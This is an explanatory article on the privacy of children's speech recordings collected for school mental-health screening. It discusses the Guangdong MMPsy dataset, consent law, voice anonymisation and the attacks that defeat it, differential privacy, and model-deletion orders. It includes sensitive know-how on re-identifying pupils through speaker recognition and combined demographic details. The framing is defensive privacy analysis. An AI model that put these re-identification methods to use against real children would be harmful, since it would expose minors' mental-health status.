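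In the United States, FERPA lets schools release records without consent for certain studies, including studies to develop "predictive tests". A screening model might conceivably qualify. But the study must be done for the schools, and in a way that prevents anyone outside the research team from identifying a pupil, so the exception wouldn't cover publishing recordings with recognisable voices. The FTC also takes the view that COPPA requires separate parental consent before the data of children under 13 is given to a third party to train AI.

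Qin and colleagues write that schools and education bureaus in Guangdong approved both the assessment service and the collection of data for research at the start, so the purposes did not change later for these institutions. Pupils could more easily miss the difference between the two. A pupil's answers could go to the school office, into a model, into a public dataset and perhaps eventually into a product, but only the first use could help her that term. A consent form could list the four uses with a box for each, but Qin and colleagues don't report whether theirs did.

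### What the Guangdong researchers released

Qin and colleagues describe MMPsy as publicly available and containing both audio and text. They link to a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. The paper mentions no licence, application procedure or promise that users must make before downloading. The repository may set such conditions, and its owner can change them at any time, so a school should check there and keep a dated copy of any conditions it finds.

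The paper also states that the team removed all sensitive information and anything that could identify a participant, but it doesn't explain how. It describes filtering out unreliable answers, cutting silences, removing background noise and correcting the transcripts. None of these steps changes the sound of a child's voice, and removing the noise probably makes it easier to recognise. The people who compared each transcript with its recording were well placed to notice names and cut them, but the voices could still identify the children.

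In 2014, European regulators set three benchmarks for anonymity: nobody should be able to single out one person's records, link records that belong to the same person, or infer something about that person from them. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses these benchmarks to test synthetic data. A recording of an unaltered voice does badly on all three. A classmate who recognises a pupil's voice can single her out, software can link the recording to a video she posted, and the label attached to the interview then reveals whether she scored 10 or more.

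### Stories, school years and class lists

A child's words can identify them even if nobody recognises the voice. A boy who mentions that his father drives the number 12 bus, or that he moved from Hunan after his parents divorced, has identified himself to anyone who knows the family. Deleting names doesn't remove these details. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* that vocabulary and phrasing can also point to a speaker.

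Ordinary facts can identify a pupil when combined. The anxiety set includes 335 pupils from grade 4. If 47% of them are girls and 9% of those girls scored over the cut-off, as in the whole set, about 14 pupils fit the description "fourth-grade girl, possibly anxious". Someone who knew this about a girl could listen to all 14 recordings in about 15 minutes. This assumes that the release gives each pupil's grade and sex, which the paper reports only as totals. Knowing the town would shorten the list further.

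Luo and colleagues were more cautious with the data from their 6,000 pupils. They withheld the video and sound and released measurements computed from them, with anonymised transcripts of the open answers. They acknowledge that this "does not establish anonymity", because text and measurements of speech or faces may still carry traces of identity. The pupils came from 250 classes, with an average of 24 in each. If the release includes class codes, anyone who identifies one pupil can narrow the search for her classmates to about two dozen pupils.

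### How software recognises a speaker

A speaker recognition system turns a recording into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that describes the voice. Its developers train a neural network on thousands of speakers until recordings of the same person give more similar lists than recordings of different people. To check whether an anonymous recording belongs to a particular girl, an attacker needs another recording of her, such as a clip from social media. The system reports a match if the lists from the two recordings are similar enough.

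A stricter threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally common. At 0% the attacker is always right, and at 50% he does no better than guessing at random, so a higher figure is better for someone trying to hide a voice.

Speaker-recognition software works very well on ordinary adult recordings. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an international contest to disguise voices, reports error rates of 0.4% for men and 8.8% for women on undisguised speech.

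Systems that recognise people by voice can identify some children accurately, even though most of these systems were trained on adults and children's voices are higher and more variable. Accuracy depends on the recordings. *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization* (Tushar, Miao and Tong, 2026) tested an adult-trained recogniser on three collections of recordings of English-speaking children. The error rate was about 15% in one collection, between 2% and 4% in another, and 0.01% in the third, whose speakers were aged 7 to 11. A child's voice changes as she grows, so a recording from grade 4 may be a poor match for her at twenty, but that doesn't protect her while she is still at school with the people most likely to be curious.

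### Disguising a voice

Researchers can disguise a pupil's voice in several ways. Simple methods raise or lower the pitch, or shift the resonances of the throat and mouth. Neural voice conversion keeps the words and timing but replaces the voice with another person's. The most drastic method transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the transcript, which discards the pupil's own pitch, pauses and rhythm.

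How well a disguise works depends on the attacker's methods. A naive attacker compares the disguised recording with an ordinary one. A better-informed attacker first runs his sample of the girl's voice through the same disguise, and a still better one retrains the recogniser on disguised speech. The contest used this last kind of attacker, and some entries still kept its error rate above 40%. The organisers then held a second contest, for attackers. Tomashenko and colleagues report that the best of them moved all the disguises under test from the band above 40% to the band that starts at 20%. Some identifying features remain after a voice is changed, such as how long the speaker holds particular sounds.

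An average error rate also hides how well people with unusual voices are protected. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested a disguise that adds random noise to the numbers describing a voice. At a noise level where the average error rate was nearly as high as it would get, an informed attacker could still confirm 20 to 30% of true matches while wrongly accepting only 1% of false ones. That result would matter much more than the average to a pupil with an unusual voice, perhaps because of a speech impairment. Tomashenko and colleagues make a related criticism of their own contest's measure, which doesn't correspond to the legal tests of singling out and linking.

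Tsaprazlis and colleagues avoid part of this problem with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Their software replaces the speaker's voice with one drawn at random from 527 donor voices. The draw can favour donors who sound like the speaker, to a degree set by a parameter called ε (epsilon). For any two speakers, the chance of drawing a particular donor can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so the choice of donor reveals little about the speaker. With ε = 100 it has 44 digits, which makes the guarantee too weak to matter in practice, although attackers in the tests still did no better than chance at that setting. In a school dataset the new voice doesn't need to resemble the child's, so the dataset's makers could draw donors completely at random, and the choice would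 then reveal nothing about the child.

The guarantee covers the voice alone. The software passes the words on unchanged, including the bus and the divorce.

### What the disguise costs

Disguising recordings preserves sadness less well than other emotions. In the contest, emotion recognition software did worst on sad speech, and for several entries it recognised almost none of it. Disguising the recordings could therefore make a dataset about depression less useful.

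The best evidence for screening comes from Guangdong itself. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes CASA, software that tries different ways of disguising a set of medical recordings and keeps one that meets its targets for privacy and usefulness. One of the paper's 14 tests used recordings, separate from MMPsy, of 1,223 Guangdong adolescents aged 10 to 18 talking about themselves. The aim was to predict suicide risk, as measured in a structured interview. In the table, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%.

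| Version of the recordings | Speaker recognition error | Accuracy in predicting suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not reported | 66.8% |
| Pitch shifted | 52% | 60.4% |
| Neural voice conversion | 47% | 62.9% |
| Transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 41% | 66.3% |

Reading the transcript in a synthetic voice barely reduced accuracy, because most of the useful signal was in the words. The model also wasn't very accurate to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In a set of interviews with Italian adults, accuracy in detecting depression rose from 85% to 90% with the same method. But when Italian adults all read the same fable aloud, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, close to guessing, because only the sound of their voices could distinguish them and the method removes it.

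This weakens the case for releasing disguised recordings at all. In the Guangdong anxiety test the sound added little to the words, so a transcript would serve most researchers nearly as well as a synthetic voice reading it. Researchers who study the sound itself need something closer to the original voice, which is the hardest version to make safe. It may not be possible to fully separate the signs of depression in a voice from the features that identify the speaker. Abramenko and colleagues adapted a network built to recognise speakers and found that it could detect some signs of depression, though less well than networks built to transcribe speech.

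CASA can also mask spoken names, places and phone numbers. On calls to a Beijing crisis line, it scored 0.86 on a measure that combines the share of sensitive passages it found with the share of its finds that were correct. If the two shares were about equal, it missed roughly one sensitive passage in seven. Cui and colleagues expect speech recognition to be less accurate on children and on dialect, which would make the masking less accurate too. They recommend human review where a leak would be unacceptable.

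The researchers disguised the voices in the adolescents' recordings but masked nothing else. They then shared the dataset with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where two of the paper's main authors also work. One expert compared 350 disguised recordings with the originals and thought them suitable for sharing under an agreement. This is reasonable support for sharing between two laboratories that know each other, but much weaker support for putting such recordings online.

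Tushar and colleagues adapted a voice conversion system to children, using 16 synthetic child-like voices as replacements. This raised the attacker's error rates to between 38% and 45%, but the figures probably overstate the protection because the attacker was naive and used software trained on adults. The converted speech was also harder to understand. The share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 15% to 17% in one collection, but from 12% to 24% among the 11- to 15-year-olds in another. The system had trouble separating two children who talked at once, which matters for recordings from a full classroom.

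### When a guardian withdraws consent

Under the GDPR, if a parent withdraws consent to the research use of a child's recording, the researchers' earlier use of it remains lawful, but they must stop using it and normally delete it. They may keep it if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously damage it. Chinese law also requires deletion after withdrawal, but if this is technically difficult, the organisation must instead stop using the data except to store and protect it.

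Deleting a pupil's recording is easy if the team can find the file, but it may not know which one is hers if it has removed every link between names and recordings. The school could keep the list of codes for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and the researchers could wait until it ends before publishing anything. The consent form can then give an accurate deadline for withdrawal. Withdrawing after a public release has very little effect, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have downloaded.

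It is harder to say whether a model trained on the recordings itself contains personal data. In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that large language models don't store personal data, because they contain only numbers from which nobody can read off a person's record. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board took the more cautious view that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge case by case. Under its test, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data it was trained on, or obtain it by querying the model, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. In practical guidance issued in 2025, the French regulator, the CNIL, expects developers to attack their own models and document what they find.

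A screening model is a less obvious danger than a chatbot because it outputs a score and can't reproduce a pupil's answers. But models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so someone who already has a pupil's recording may be able to work out whether that pupil was in the training set. The model of Qin and colleagues also contains, by design, two averages computed from training transcripts, one for pupils over the cut-off and one for the rest. In the anxiety version, the average for pupils over the cut-off combines the transcripts of about 563 pupils, so it reveals practically nothing about any one of them. This model might well be anonymous under the Board's test, but somebody should try such attacks on it before saying so.

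Qin and colleagues trained their model on two gaming graphics cards, with about 117 hours of speech in the anxiety set. A team with similar equipment could retrain once a term, leaving out the recordings of everyone who had withdrawn. Developers often object that retraining a model after each withdrawal would be too expensive, which can be true of a large language model.

### Orders to delete models

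Regulators can order more than the deletion of one child's data at a family's request. The Board's opinion accepts that an authority may order a developer to erase an unlawfully collected dataset, or even the model trained on it. The FTC has secured both remedies in a case about children. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app collected data such as weight and food intake from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or obtaining their consent. In the settlement of March 2022, WW and Kurbo agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

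The second of these is the most expensive for a company that sells screening software, because losing the model means losing the product, while a fine for faulty consent is a one-off cost. The case ended in a settlement, so no court has ruled on the limits of the remedy, for instance whether it covers a later model built on the first.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and hadn't fully honoured parents' requests to delete them. The settlement order bars Amazon from creating or improving its products with voice data that people have asked it to delete.

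A regulator can make a company destroy its own model, but it would struggle to have a dataset destroyed once laboratories in a dozen countries have copied it from a public website.

### Why share at all?

Researchers have very little data on young people's speech and mental health. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) relies on a Chinese depression collection with 78 participants and an American one with 275. *Automatic Depression Detection* (2022) introduced a Chinese collection with 162 student volunteers. MMPsy is far larger, and its speakers are schoolchildren.

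Sharing data also lets outsiders test claims, which they cannot do with a company's private dataset. After Luo and colleagues released their data, 105 teams submitted valid results to the accompanying contest. On the screening task, the best team scored 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and the organisers' own system scored 0.46. If a supplier promises much better results from similar recordings, a school now has some reason to ask how it would achieve them.

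The argument about bias is sound, but researchers can check whether a tool works equally well for girls and boys, or for children from Cantonese-speaking homes, only if the dataset records sex and home language. These details also make pupils easier to identify. Removing them protects pupils but leaves any bias undetected.

So the choice is mostly about who gets what, and on what terms:

| Way of sharing | What outsiders get | What they can check | What can go wrong |
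|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Recordings, transcripts and scores | Almost everything | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Measurements and transcripts | Numbers and text | New models, but not the original sound | Both may still identify a pupil |
| Controlled access | The full data, under a contract or on a secure server | Almost everything, more slowly | A user breaks the contract |
| Publishing only the model | Software they can run | How it performs on other pupils | Traces of the training data in the model |
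| Analysis on the device | Nothing, or totals | Very little without a separate study | A stolen or shared device |
| Synthetic data | Invented pupils | Whether their code runs | Details copied from real children |

Controlled access relies on agreements. The *Modified Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 (No Resharing)* licence on NITRC, an American website for sharing brain research data, requires the data's owner to approve each request separately. It forbids users to pass the data on or to use models derived from it commercially. Users of another NITRC dataset, *behavioral data MPILMBB v3*, must promise not to try to identify or contact participants. A promise doesn't stop a determined person, but it deters people who are only curious and gives the owner grounds to cut off access. A secure server gives stronger protection, because researchers send their code to it and take away only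 the results.

Abramenko and colleagues released their best model but kept the 65,000 recordings private. A school district can test the model on its own volunteers, which is the check that matters most to a buyer. Nobody outside the team can check the recordings or labels used to build it.

On-device analysis suits screening better than research, because if a tablet computes the score and then deletes the recording, there is nothing to reuse. Schools can still help train a shared model through federated learning, in which each school's computer calculates adjustments to the model and sends only those. The adjustments can reveal information about pupils, so developers often add noise to them.

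Synthetic data is the least useful option for testing. A generator trained on Guangdong interviews can produce only the patterns it learned from them, so good results on synthetic pupils mainly show that the screening model is consistent with the generator. Synthetic voices are more useful for hiding speakers' identities, which is how Tushar and colleagues used them.

For recordings first made for a school check, controlled access on a secure server seems the best of these options, with separate consent from the guardian and the pupil. Researchers outside the server could have transcripts that a person has read and cleaned. Releasing the audio openly is hard to justify when the sound adds so little, and a ten-year-old can't weigh up what a stranger with better software might do with her recording when she is thirty.
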